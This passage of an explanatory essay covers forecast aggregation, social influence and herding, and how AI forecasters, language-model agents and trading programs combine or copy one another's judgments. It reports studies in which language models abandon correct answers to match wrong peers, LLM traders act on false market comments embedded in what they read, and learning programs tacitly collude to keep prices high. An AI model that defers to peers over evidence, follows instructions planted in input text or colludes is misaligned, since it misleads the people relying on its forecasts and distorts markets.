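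By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, a group's error equals its average member's error minus the members' disagreement. If disagreement fell and the group's error barely changed, the average member must have become more accurate. A later reanalysis by Farrell confirmed that the students individually gained from seeing other estimates. The group as a whole gained little. The outside observer was worse off because the truth now lay closer to the edge of the group's range and the students had become more confident.

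Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of network or to a control group that saw no other estimates. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of contacts, while one person in each centralised network had far more influence than the rest. The average estimate became more accurate in decentralised networks, but in centralised ones it was as likely to get worse as to get better, depending on the person at the centre.

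Their explanation starts from a simple rule, in which each person's new estimate is

α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of the estimates seen

Suppose the true value is 100, and three people estimate 100, 140 and 180. Each sees the other two estimates. If α is 0.5 for everyone, the estimates become 130, 140 and 150, which are closer together but still average 140. If the accurate person instead has an α of 0.9, the estimates become 106, 140 and 150, and the average falls to 132. Influence helps in this case because people with better estimates change them less. If α is 0.5 for all three, but the people who estimated 100 and 140 see only the estimate of 180, the average rises to 150.

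Network structure cannot explain why the two experiments disagree, because the Zurich students all saw the same information about the whole group, so none held a more central position than the others. Becker (2018) argues in a dissertation that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement. The teams also used different averages. Lorenz and colleagues judged groups by the geometric mean because a few very large guesses distorted the ordinary mean. For Switzerland's population density, the first estimates had an ordinary mean of 2,644 people per square kilometer and a geometric mean of 132, while the true figure was 184. Becker and colleagues studied the ordinary mean and the median.

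Which kind of network works better also depends on how skewed the first guesses are. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Decentralised influence worked better when first estimates roughly followed a bell curve, and centralised influence worked better when a few were extremely high. Giving one random member extra weight usually dilutes those extreme guesses. This argument for centralised influence seems weaker for probability forecasts, which cannot exceed 100%, than for estimates of population density, which have no such limit.

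### When language models see their peers' answers

Experimenters usually test how peers affect a language model by asking it a question, then asking again while showing it the answers of supposed peers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports this experiment on 23 open models, using questions from MMLU (many school and university subjects), GPQA (hard science questions) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The table shows how often a model dropped a correct answer for the peers' wrong one.

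| Peers' answers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who sound certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who give a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The models switched answers more often when they saw more peers. Peers were less persuasive on all three tests when they stated certainty, and slightly more persuasive when they gave a reason. People may respond differently to confidence, since *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that seeing how confident others were led people to change their predictions for the worse. The models switched most where they were least able to check an answer, and their size made no difference. Correct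 answers that were only lucky guesses inflate the switching rates. The models probably knew the MMLU answers they kept after seeing one wrong peer, but they abandoned 14.7% of those when they saw four wrong peers.

These rates do not show by themselves that models trust their peers too much. Suppose a model and its four peers are each right on 70% of four-option questions and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If the peers are independent and all choose the same option, different from the model's, the odds are 343 to 1 in favor of their answer over the model's, and the model should switch. If the peers are four copies of one model, the odds are even. Hussain and Nielbo chose the questions so that the peers were wrong. Agreement on a wrong answer would be rare among independent peers and much more common among similar ones.

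A better test is whether models switch more readily when their peers are right. Hussain and Nielbo measured how often a model kept a correct answer when its peers were wrong and how often it accepted a correction when they were right. Instructions meant to reduce conformity improved the first but worsened the second. The strongest method from earlier research, asking models to reflect on their answer, made them keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers but accept 15.3 points fewer corrections. Only step-by-step reasoning improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, and only on MMLU subjects where models could usually derive the answer. On the other two tests, it had the same trade-off as the instructions. A model needs some evidence of its own to tell good peers from bad, and models often have little such evidence on questions about the future.

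Models also respond to who their peers are, but not sensibly. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about the peers, 16.4% when the peers came from the model's own family (an increase that could be chance), and 6.9% when they came from another family (a clear decrease). Models from one family tend to share errors, so agreement from another family is stronger evidence and should sway a model more. Conformity also changed when the labels were meaningless, as a model assigned to "Group Blue" followed Blue peers 16.4% of the time and Green peers 4.2%. Step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects.

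Models differ widely, which averages do not show. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that the share of agents that gave in to their peers ranged from 8% for a small Qwen model to 90% for a Llama model. It also reports that agents that give in can still represent their original premise internally. Like the third forecaster in the cascade, they have information that their answer does not show.

### Tests built like cascades

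*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave each of nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one private signal and the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompt stated how accurate the signal and advisers were, so the correct probability could be calculated with Bayes' rule. When the signal and advisers were right 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers more than 1.5 times the correct weight and their own signal about 0.8 times the correct weight. When the accuracies were 67% or 70%, the models gave both too little weight.

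The excess looks modest in the published probabilities. The models averaged 68% confidence where the weak evidence justified 65%, and 87% where stronger evidence justified 93%. Still, they relied most on others when the evidence was weak, which is when a cascade is most likely to go wrong.

Advisers in that test did not react to one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which influence could build up between agents. It repeated the Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people could download unfamiliar songs and see how often others had done so. In each population, 720 agents, all running on one model, took turns choosing four of 48 new songs by title, reading the lyrics and deciding which to recommend. Each condition had eight separate populations in which agents saw the running totals from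 earlier agents, starting from zero. A further population chose without seeing any totals.

Under the stronger form of influence, which also ranked the songs by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. This was true of all 13 models. On average, the models' choices moved about four times as far from independent judgment as people's had in 2006. In human populations, later choices agreed better with independent taste in 15 of 16 cases, while the models showed no consistent improvement.

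The comparison with people is rough because the 2006 participants listened to the songs, while the agents had only text. The task also had no right answer, and nobody rewarded the agents for accuracy. More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, outcomes for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied slightly less across populations than outcomes for people did. But a model that herds less does not necessarily recover from an early mistake.

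The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports an even stronger effect of order. When large models judged the same application in sequence, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an error. The paper attributes this to the first decision being passed from one model to the next. But similar models might agree nearly as often if they judged separately, so the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish copying from shared error.

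### Probability forecasts and market prices

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) ran the test closest to real forecasting. They put 202 Metaculus questions to groups of three models. Each model gave a probability, read all three forecasts with their reasoning and then gave a second probability. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one of these models. The table gives the logarithmic loss of each group's median forecast (lower is better).

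| Group | Background information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the improvement in the top row is statistically significant, and it would not be after a strict correction for running four tests. It is more informative to compare groups of different models with groups of copies. When all members had the same information, the different models improved by 0.020 and the copies got worse by 0.020. If the two results are independent, that gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which is fair evidence that models gain more from reading forecasts by different models than by copies of themselves. When each member had different information, the gap could easily be chance.

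The experiment provides little evidence on whether models can pool facts. The background information, summaries of Metaculus comments, did not significantly improve the models' first forecasts, so they had little of value to pass on. The different models may have gained by spotting flaws in one another's reasoning, flaws that copies of one model are more likely to share. Copies of Llama gained a few points from debate in the experiment by Begin and colleagues, but those were factual questions.

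Many AI forecasters also see a market price, which summarises a crowd's forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the crowd's estimate the most powerful single input when one is available. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models given market prices stayed close to them, but rated outcomes as nearly certain less often than the market did.

Staying close to the market price is sensible for a client who buys one forecast, since Alur and colleagues found that the price can be more accurate than the model in actively traded markets. It is less helpful to a client who already has the price, because Tiwari and colleagues found that models add less to existing forecasts after seeing them. Recording one forecast before the model sees the price and another afterwards would serve both clients. The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Forecasting Future Language*,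 models gave better-calibrated forecasts when told to treat the price as a baseline to evaluate, particularly when the price was in the middle of the range.

### Counting one source five times

A reader who sees five matching forecasts has to decide how many independent pieces of evidence they reflect. Suppose a certain kind of bank fails 10% of the time, and five AI systems each find evidence that triples the odds of failure. Each publishes a forecast of 25%. If they found five independent pieces of evidence, the odds should triple five times, and the right forecast is 96%. If all five read the same news story, the right forecast is still 25%. Treating shared evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. A plain average of the five forecasts gives 25% in both cases, which avoids double counting but ignores the extra evidence when the systems found it independently.

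Correlation neglect makes cascades more dangerous. A rational observer knows that ten identical announcements may contain only two signals, and stays 69% confident. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) compares this observer with a naive one who treats every announcement as a new signal. The cascade starts at the same point for both, but the naive observer's confidence keeps growing without limit. After ten announcements it is 98%, although the group is still right only 69% of the time. The naive observer's expected Brier loss is then 0.30, worse than both the rational observer's 0.21 and the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

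*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured correlation neglect in recent models. The prompts described two sources that each issued three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompts stated how closely reports from the same source depended on each other. The correct weight for three agreeing reports could therefore be calculated exactly. The table compares it with the weight that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, gave them.

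| Correlation between a source's reports | Three agreeing reports are worth | Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Haiku treated three copies as almost three separate reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are larger, gave almost exactly the correct weights. GPT-6 Luna gave too little weight to all the reports.

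Developers often try to prevent double counting by telling a model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues found that this instruction made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies and less accurate when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction faithfully, which raised their expected Brier loss with independent reports from about 0.133 to 0.177 because they discarded good evidence that they had been weighing correctly.

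The best models can evidently do the arithmetic when told how the sources depend on one another, but a forecaster reading the news has to work that out for itself. Newspapers often reword the agency stories and press releases they reprint. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that, by standard measures of similarity in meaning, independent reports of an event are nearly as close to the original story as rewrites of it are. The paper instead links rewrites by the names and quotations they share. Published forecasts are even harder to trace, because a bare probability contains no names or quotations.

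## What financial markets, prediction markets and traffic show

During the "Flash Crash" of 2010, American shares briefly lost nearly a trillion dollars. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) treats the crash as a case of trading algorithms that failed together because they followed similar rules. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) lists it among episodes that human irrationality helped to cause. The fall in prices fits both accounts, and nobody can rerun the day with different traders to test them. In real markets, shared models, copying and feedback usually occur together, so instability alone is weak evidence for any one of them.

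### The losses of August 2007

On August 7 and 8, 2007, hedge funds that picked shares with mathematical models suffered losses that were almost impossible according to their own statistics. Major indexes of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities did not move unusually on those days. The following week, newspapers reported that some of the most consistently profitable of these funds had lost 5–30% since the start of the month.

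The funds kept their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007) calculated in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* how a simple strategy of the same kind would have done. Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against an equal value of shares that did better. It lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on three successive days, then gained 5.92% on the fourth. Its typical daily movement in 2006 had been 0.52%.

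Khandani and Lo think one large fund with similar holdings had to sell quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgage-related investments. Its trades moved prices against every fund that held the same shares. Those funds cut their own positions to limit losses, which moved prices further.

Borrowing made the losses worse. The test strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds had borrowed more to keep up their profits. A fund with eight dollars of positions for every dollar of its own money would have lost about 27% in the three days. If it had then cut its positions, it would have missed part of the recovery.

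The recovery is the best clue to the cause, because prices would have had little reason to recover within a day if the models had all misjudged the same companies. The funds' forecasts may have been sound. The funds seem to have failed together because they held the same shares and reacted to losses in the same way, which a measure of forecast error such as ρ would not have revealed in advance.

Khandani and Lo also ran the strategy on data from August 1998, when a Russian default forced funds that traded bonds to sell quickly, and found no sign of stress. They suggest that by 2007 far more money followed such strategies and hedge funds had become more closely connected. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial because they saw no fund's trades, and they call their hypotheses tentative. In a later paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo traced the selling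 to August 1 and August 6, and concluded that traders who normally absorb such sales withdrew money starting on August 8. Some of the damage may therefore have come from a lack of buyers.

### Markets with more and more language-model traders

Andrew Lo, who co-wrote both papers on 2007, also co-wrote the 2026 study by Ross and colleagues. They simulated a market for one asset, so they always knew its true value. Over 100 rounds, the value starts at 100, jumps to 120 a third of the way through and drops to 90 two-thirds of the way through. Language-model traders see the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. The other traders buy and sell at random. After each round, the price moves in proportion to purchases minus sales.

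Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with copies of one language model at a time, raising the models' share of traders from zero to 100%. For all three models, a higher share kept the price closer to the true value. At 100%, the average gap between price and true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller for models that traded more aggressively when the price was off by a given amount. Using identical models did no harm here because the information they shared was roughly right.

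In the next experiment, every trader also read eight market comments each round. When the comments were vague and mixed, language models still tracked the true value better than random traders did. When all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the value was 25–30% too high, the error grew as the share of language models rose. In markets without random traders, it reached five to seven times the error in markets with only random traders.

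The language models seem to have pushed the price well past the value that the false comments implied. Assuming that the price starts at 100, random traders should miss by at least 10 points on average, because the true value is 20 points away in a third of the rounds and 10 points away in another third. The language models' error was five to seven times as large, which would be at least 50–70 points. If they had simply believed the comments and moved the price to the false value, the error would have been only about 30 points.

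This experiment isolates a cause much better than the events of August 2007 do, because only the comments differed between the two conditions. But it is an extreme case. The comments told traders to use the lower value, so the result partly measures how readily models follow instructions in text they read. No trader had a separate source of information, and no market mixed different models.

Volatility, the size of the price's swings, rose with the share of language models even when the comments were harmless. Some of that volatility is healthy, since a price has to move to follow a value that jumps.

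Ross and colleagues also argue that better models can make markets riskier because they act more alike. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's orders explained by the gap between price and value. The remainders were more closely correlated among more capable models. By their figures, averaging even a very large number of models would remove only about half the variance of these remainders, about as much as averaging two independent traders would.

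The remainders may not be errors, though, because the scenarios also varied price trends and analysts' opinions, and two good models might respond to these in the same sensible way. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that such responses can be well reasoned. They found that models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies, and concluded that buying from more companies would not address the main problem. But seven models are weak evidence for that conclusion. If they came from the eight that the paper lists, which include two from each of four companies, only three of the 21 pairs shared a company.

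### Herding, runs and collusion in experiments

To study copying, Hansen and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, gave language models an experiment that 32 finance professionals in London had done years earlier. Traders take turns to buy or sell an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees all the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

The setting resembles an information cascade, except that the price moves. In Banerjee's example, a restaurant costs the same however many people choose it. Here a program raises the price after each purchase and lowers it after each sale, so the price reflects what earlier traders knew. If the price is 60, a trader with a good signal should value the asset at 78 and buy, and one with a bad signal should value it at 39 and sell. The same reasoning works at any price, so in the basic version nobody gains by ignoring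 their own signal to follow the crowd.

The professionals followed their signals in only 46% of decisions in this version, and the models did so in 61%. These figures rise to 65% and 90% if they include traders who followed one signal and did not trade on the other. Across the versions that Hansen and Lee compared, the professionals ignored their signals to trade with or against the crowd about 20% of the time, and the models did so 0–9% of the time. When the models did this, they usually traded against the crowd.

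In another version, the program adjusts the price too slowly, so following earlier buyers can be profitable. The models still relied heavily on their own signals and gave up some profit. They herded more when the prompt told them when herding was worthwhile, but still tended to avoid it. In contrast, Hussain and Nielbo found that models conformed strongly when they read their peers' answers, so a model's independence in one task does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

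Models that herd less can still share errors. Hansen and Lee gave each trader its own randomly drawn signal, whereas copies of a model in a real market might all read the same news. They leave that problem to other research. When red stood for good news and green for bad in one of their tests, the models rarely traded sensibly, apparently because they had learned the usual meaning of the colours. Such learned habits may be one source of shared error, since all copies of a model would have them. The four models they tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

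*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also found that language models in experimental markets did not reproduce the large price bubbles common among human players. The models' strategies relied more on the asset's underlying value and varied less from trader to trader than people's did.

A bank run is a harder test, because the best decision depends on what everyone else does. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied a similar case, a mutual fund whose investors can withdraw early. Early withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at low prices, which hurts those who stay. If the fund's investments are very good, everyone should stay, and if they are very bad, everyone should leave. In between, either outcome can happen because investors expect it.

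Anand and colleagues compared language models with Q-learning programs, which learn the value of each action by trial and error. When the fund had some risk of default, the Q-learners withdrew too often, even though the average return from staying was unchanged. For example, if staying gains $10 nine times out of ten and loses $40 otherwise, while leaving always gains $3, staying is better by $2 on average. But a program that has an early loss may start leaving every time, so it never receives the gains that would correct its low estimate of staying.

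The language models worked out the average return and correctly ignored the default risk. They had difficulty in the middle range, where copies of one model formed different beliefs about what the others would do, even with identical prompts, so some withdrew and others stayed. Slightly different private signals about the fund's investments made them more consistent, because the signals helped them predict one another. Giving copies of a model different information can therefore make them act more alike.

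Trading programs might also learn to coordinate for profit. Anand and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices and learned, without communicating, to keep them above the competitive level. Hansen and Lee describe simulations by Dou and colleagues in which trading programs behaved similarly. If such programs hold back orders to protect a joint profit, prices will reflect less of their information. But this evidence comes from simulations, and the Q-learners in the mutual fund coordinated on withdrawals that left them worse off, so learning programs do not reliably find the most profitable arrangement.

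### What regulators have seen so far

Central banks have warned about AI traders more than they have seen them cause trouble. In April, Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a British parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would endanger the financial system (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Agentic AI carries out sequences of actions on its own. In the June speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden said that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

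Neither the letter nor the speech reports a market disruption caused by AI traders. The letter links AI to falls in software companies' shares early in 2026, but it attributes them to investors' fears that AI would disrupt those companies' business. That explanation concerns forecasts about AI, whether or not AI made them.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warned that advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike in a crisis, much as the funds did in 2007. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* adds that AI risks will probably increase, perhaps rapidly. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of AI agents lead to herding.

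The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has similar concerns. Its October 2025 report examined firms' reliance on a small number of technology suppliers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). The board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists herding through common models and data as a risk, and notes that a supplier may replace the model behind a product without adequate notice. Many firms' forecasts could then change on the same day without the firms knowing why, which makes the absence of a known incident less reassuring.

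### Whether automated traders profit from forecasts or speed

Prediction markets should be easier to study, since Polymarket's trades are public. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a record of 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts ("wallets") between November 2022 and March 2026. The average of 237 trades per wallet suggests that some wallets trade very heavily. But one person can use several wallets, several people can share one, and heavy trading does not prove that a program controls the wallet.

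Even steady profits in a wallet that clearly belongs to a program may not show that AI forecasts better than the market, because a program can profit without forecasting anything. If one exchange sells "yes" for 55 cents and another sells "no" on the same event for 40 cents, a program can buy both for 95 cents and receive a dollar whatever happens, minus fees. Another program might offer to buy at 48 cents and sell at 52, and earn the difference from impatient traders. A third might bet on the price of a cryptocurrency using a data feed that is a second faster than other traders'.

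Evidence from elections suggests that better forecasts earn little in busy markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculated what traders would have earned by betting against Kalshi's prices. No forecasting model based on polls would have made money in the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million. One model clearly beat Kalshi in House districts, where the contracts were six days old and few people had traded. This fits Tiwari and colleagues' finding that language models add most to forecasts that few people have contributed to.

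A trader who trusted Polymarket's prices and bet on them at Kalshi would have earned 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contest. One election result decided that return, so it is weak evidence that Polymarket forecast better. In the governors' races the same approach lost money, and a trader who did the reverse earned 23 cents per dollar.

The profits that AI forecasting companies report are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The gains Preseen reported on Kalshi would mean its money grew almost fivefold every month, but readers cannot tell how much of that growth came from forecasts. Companies also have more reason to publicise successful accounts than failed ones. FutureSearch's founder, writing in Asterisk (2026), says the company's AI outperformed most human traders on a prediction market in 2024. That market used play money, so professional traders with fast connections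 had little to gain from it.

One could separate the two sources of profit by recalculating a program's returns as if every order had arrived an hour late. The delay would remove most of the profit from speed but leave most of the profit from knowing something that the market learns only days later. This test needs trading histories like those in *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026), which reconstructs them for individual wallets and examines whether the wallets' profits persist.

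Fast or well-informed traders may not make prices more accurate. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) measured "toxic" order flow, meaning trades in which the other side tends to lose money because it knew less or reacted too slowly. Markets with more toxic flow had larger forecasting errors. The traders may not have caused those errors, since events that are hard to forecast could also attract them.

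Most of these markets also provide little evidence about feedback. According to Asterisk, about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi is bet on sports, and a team's odds seldom change how it plays. Feedback is more likely with geopolitical contracts, because news outlets quote their prices to people who may act on them. Asterisk counts 2,821 contracts on wars, epidemics, bank failures and other risks across Kalshi and Polymarket, with $3.8 billion in total trades.

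### A quiet road that fills up

Traffic allows a cleaner test of self-defeating forecasts, because travel times depend on how many drivers choose each road. In a Bonn experiment published in 2007, Reinhard Selten and colleagues had groups of 18 people choose between a main road and a side road 200 times, with higher earnings for shorter trips. The roads were equally fast when 12 people took the main road and 6 took the side road. The groups averaged very close to that split, but the numbers kept fluctuating until the end, and people who changed roads more often tended to earn less.

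The participants decided for themselves, whereas a navigation app can send the same advice to everyone. Suppose the main road takes 6 minutes plus 2 for every car on it, and the side road takes 12 minutes plus 3 for every car. With 12 cars on the main road and 6 on the side road, both trips take 30 minutes. If all 18 cars are on the main road, the trip takes 42 minutes, while the side road would take 15 minutes for one driver who switched. If the app sends all 18 to the side road, the trip takes 66 minutes. The app's data are accurate, but its 15-minute forecast holds only if one car switches, and it gave that forecast to all 18.

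In Bonn, groups that saw the travel times on both roads switched roads less often than groups that saw only the time on their own road. Giving drivers more information therefore does not necessarily make traffic less stable, at least when they respond to it in different ways.

The randomised test described earlier for bank forecasts could also measure a traffic app's influence, but the company behind the app would have to change the forecast for everyone on randomly chosen days. Showing a longer travel time to only half of the drivers would not work, because both halves share the same road and the same delays.

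On a single road this could take years. If the app's influence were 0.2, as in the earlier example, and travel times typically varied by three minutes from day to day, the company would need about 1,800 days with the extra minute and 1,800 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Adding five minutes instead of one would cut that to 72 days of each kind but would mislead drivers more. An app that covers thousands of roads could collect the data much faster, provided that the roads are far enough apart not to affect one another. But if rival apps respond to the emptier road by sending their own users there, the trip slows down again and the experiment understates the first app's influence.

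## Which kinds of diversity make a group more accurate

It is easy to add variety to a group of ten copies of one model. A new member may disagree with the rest because it has read something they missed or because it is careless. In Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, both kinds of disagreement equally lower the group's error relative to its members' average error. But the newcomer's own errors count toward that average, so it helps only if those errors differ enough from the others' to make up for their size.

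### When a weaker forecaster helps

Let forecaster A have a typical error of σA and forecaster B a larger one, σB, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The plain average of their forecasts has an error variance of

(σA² + σB² + 2ρσAσB) / 4

Averaging beats A alone if this is less than σA², which means

σB² + 2ρσAσB < 3σA²

If B's typical error is 20% larger than A's, the condition becomes 1.44 + 2.4ρ < 3, so ρ must be below 0.65.

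A plain average gives B half the weight, which is a lot for the weaker forecaster. If B instead gets a weight of w, the variance is

σA² − 2w(σA² − ρσAσB) + a term in w²

When w is small, the last term hardly matters, and B helps as long as the bracket is positive. With the best weights, B therefore helps whenever

ρ < σA/σB

For the same B, this limit is 0.83. The table gives the error variance of the combination, with A alone counting as 1.

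| Error correlation ρ | Plain average | Best weights | Best weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 32% |
| 0.7 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 1.09 | 0.997 | 8% |

When ρ is between 0.65 and 0.83, B is useful only if you know how little weight to give it, and you need a record of past outcomes to learn that. Tiwari and colleagues reach the same condition in a different way, since the quantity M in their formula is negative exactly when ρ is below σA/σB.

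A forecaster that differs from another only by random noise never meets this condition. Suppose B copies A and adds unrelated noise to every forecast. The noise raises σB and lowers ρ, but only to σA/σB, so the best weight on B is zero.

Random outcomes raise the correlation between forecasters' measured errors, but they don't change whether adding a forecaster helps. Suppose A misjudges the probabilities by 10 points and B by 12, with a correlation of 0.5, so B helps. If both are instead measured against what happened, on events with a 30% chance, the randomness of the outcomes adds the same amount to σA², σB² and the covariance ρσAσB, and therefore adds equally to both sides of each condition. The raw correlation rises to 0.97, but the limits rise to 0.98 and 0.99, so B still helps. A very high raw correlation is therefore not enough reason to reject a forecaster, though the improvement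 in the group's Brier score will be small.

It is harder for a new forecaster to improve a team's forecast than a single forecaster's. Suppose ten forecasters each miss by 10 points and have a ρ of 0.7, so that their average misses by 8.5. An eleventh that misses by 12 points improves the plain average only if its correlation with each member is below 0.58. With the best weights, the limit rises only to 0.61. A newcomer whose correlation with each member was 0.7, the same as theirs with one another, would therefore make the plain average worse.

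### Five models and 101 possible teams

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic looked for the best team of five forecasts. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The forecasts came from five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on other forecasting questions. They ran the research phase in advance and put the results into fixed prompts. They scored all 101 possible teams with up to three forecasts from the same model.

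The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Aitchison and colleagues measured how much each model mattered by comparing this team with the best team that excluded that model. On the Metaculus scale, answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Model left out | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained model | about 0.6 |
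| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other commercial models. GPT-5 and Gemini gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other.

The result fits the theory, but luck may have produced much of it. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team and scored it on the same 113 questions, and they give no confidence intervals. One question could account for Grok 4's entire lead. If four forecasts are 5%, Grok 4's is 95% and the event happens, Grok 4 raises the average forecast from 5% to 23%. This adds 220 points on that question, or 1.9 points averaged over all 113. Aitchison and colleagues regard the order of the models as robust and the exact sizes as indicative, but without intervals even the order is uncertain.

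### Pairs of weaker models

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with forecasts from ForecastBench. They sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions, and set aside the most accurate forecaster in each group. Then they tested all 1,121 pairs of the remaining forecasters.

Their results show how much the weights matter:

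| | Plain average | Weights learned from other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pair does at least as well as both its members | 66% | 96% |
| Pair does at least as well as the group's best forecaster | 6% | 28% |

In about a third of pairs, then, a plain average was worse than simply using the better member. Learned weights nearly always avoided this.

Some of that advantage probably has nothing to do with diversity. The learned weights did not have to add up to 100%, so they could also correct forecasts that tended to be too high. For example, giving each of two forecasters a weight of 40% lowers any forecast they agree on by a fifth. But Peng and colleagues found that correcting forecasters one at a time could not generally explain the gains. Closely related questions could also fall in both the training half and the test half, which would make the learned weights look better than they are.

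In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the best forecaster, but this count depends on picking the pair after seeing the test results. Teams of three did so in 12 groups, and teams of four and five in 11, so nearly all of the benefit came from adding a second forecaster.

### Ten good bots and 274 mixed ones

In the FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus has bots forecast events that have not yet happened and compares them with a team of ten professional forecasters. The score for each question is

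100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

The ten best bots scored −1.25 as a team in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer, and neither result differs significantly from zero. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer. On a typical yes-or-no question, that is like giving a 62% chance to an event that the professionals gave 70%, and that then happened.

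A high error correlation explains why adding bots stops helping, but the full group would not have done so much worse unless the extra bots were also less accurate. Suppose the ten best bots each miss by 10 points and the other 264 by 15, and every pair has a ρ of 0.7. The average of the best ten misses by 8.5 points, and the average of all 274 by 12.4. Weak forecasters can be very useful in large numbers, but only if they make different mistakes. If the errors in this example were independent, the average of all 274 would miss by 0.9 points and the average of the best ten by 3.2.

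Metaculus uses the median forecast for yes-or-no questions. A few wild forecasts have little effect on the median, but it still follows the majority when most of the group is weak. More than 60 of the 173 bots in the spring tournament were Metaculus's own and ran the same prompt on different models, some of which were poor forecasters.

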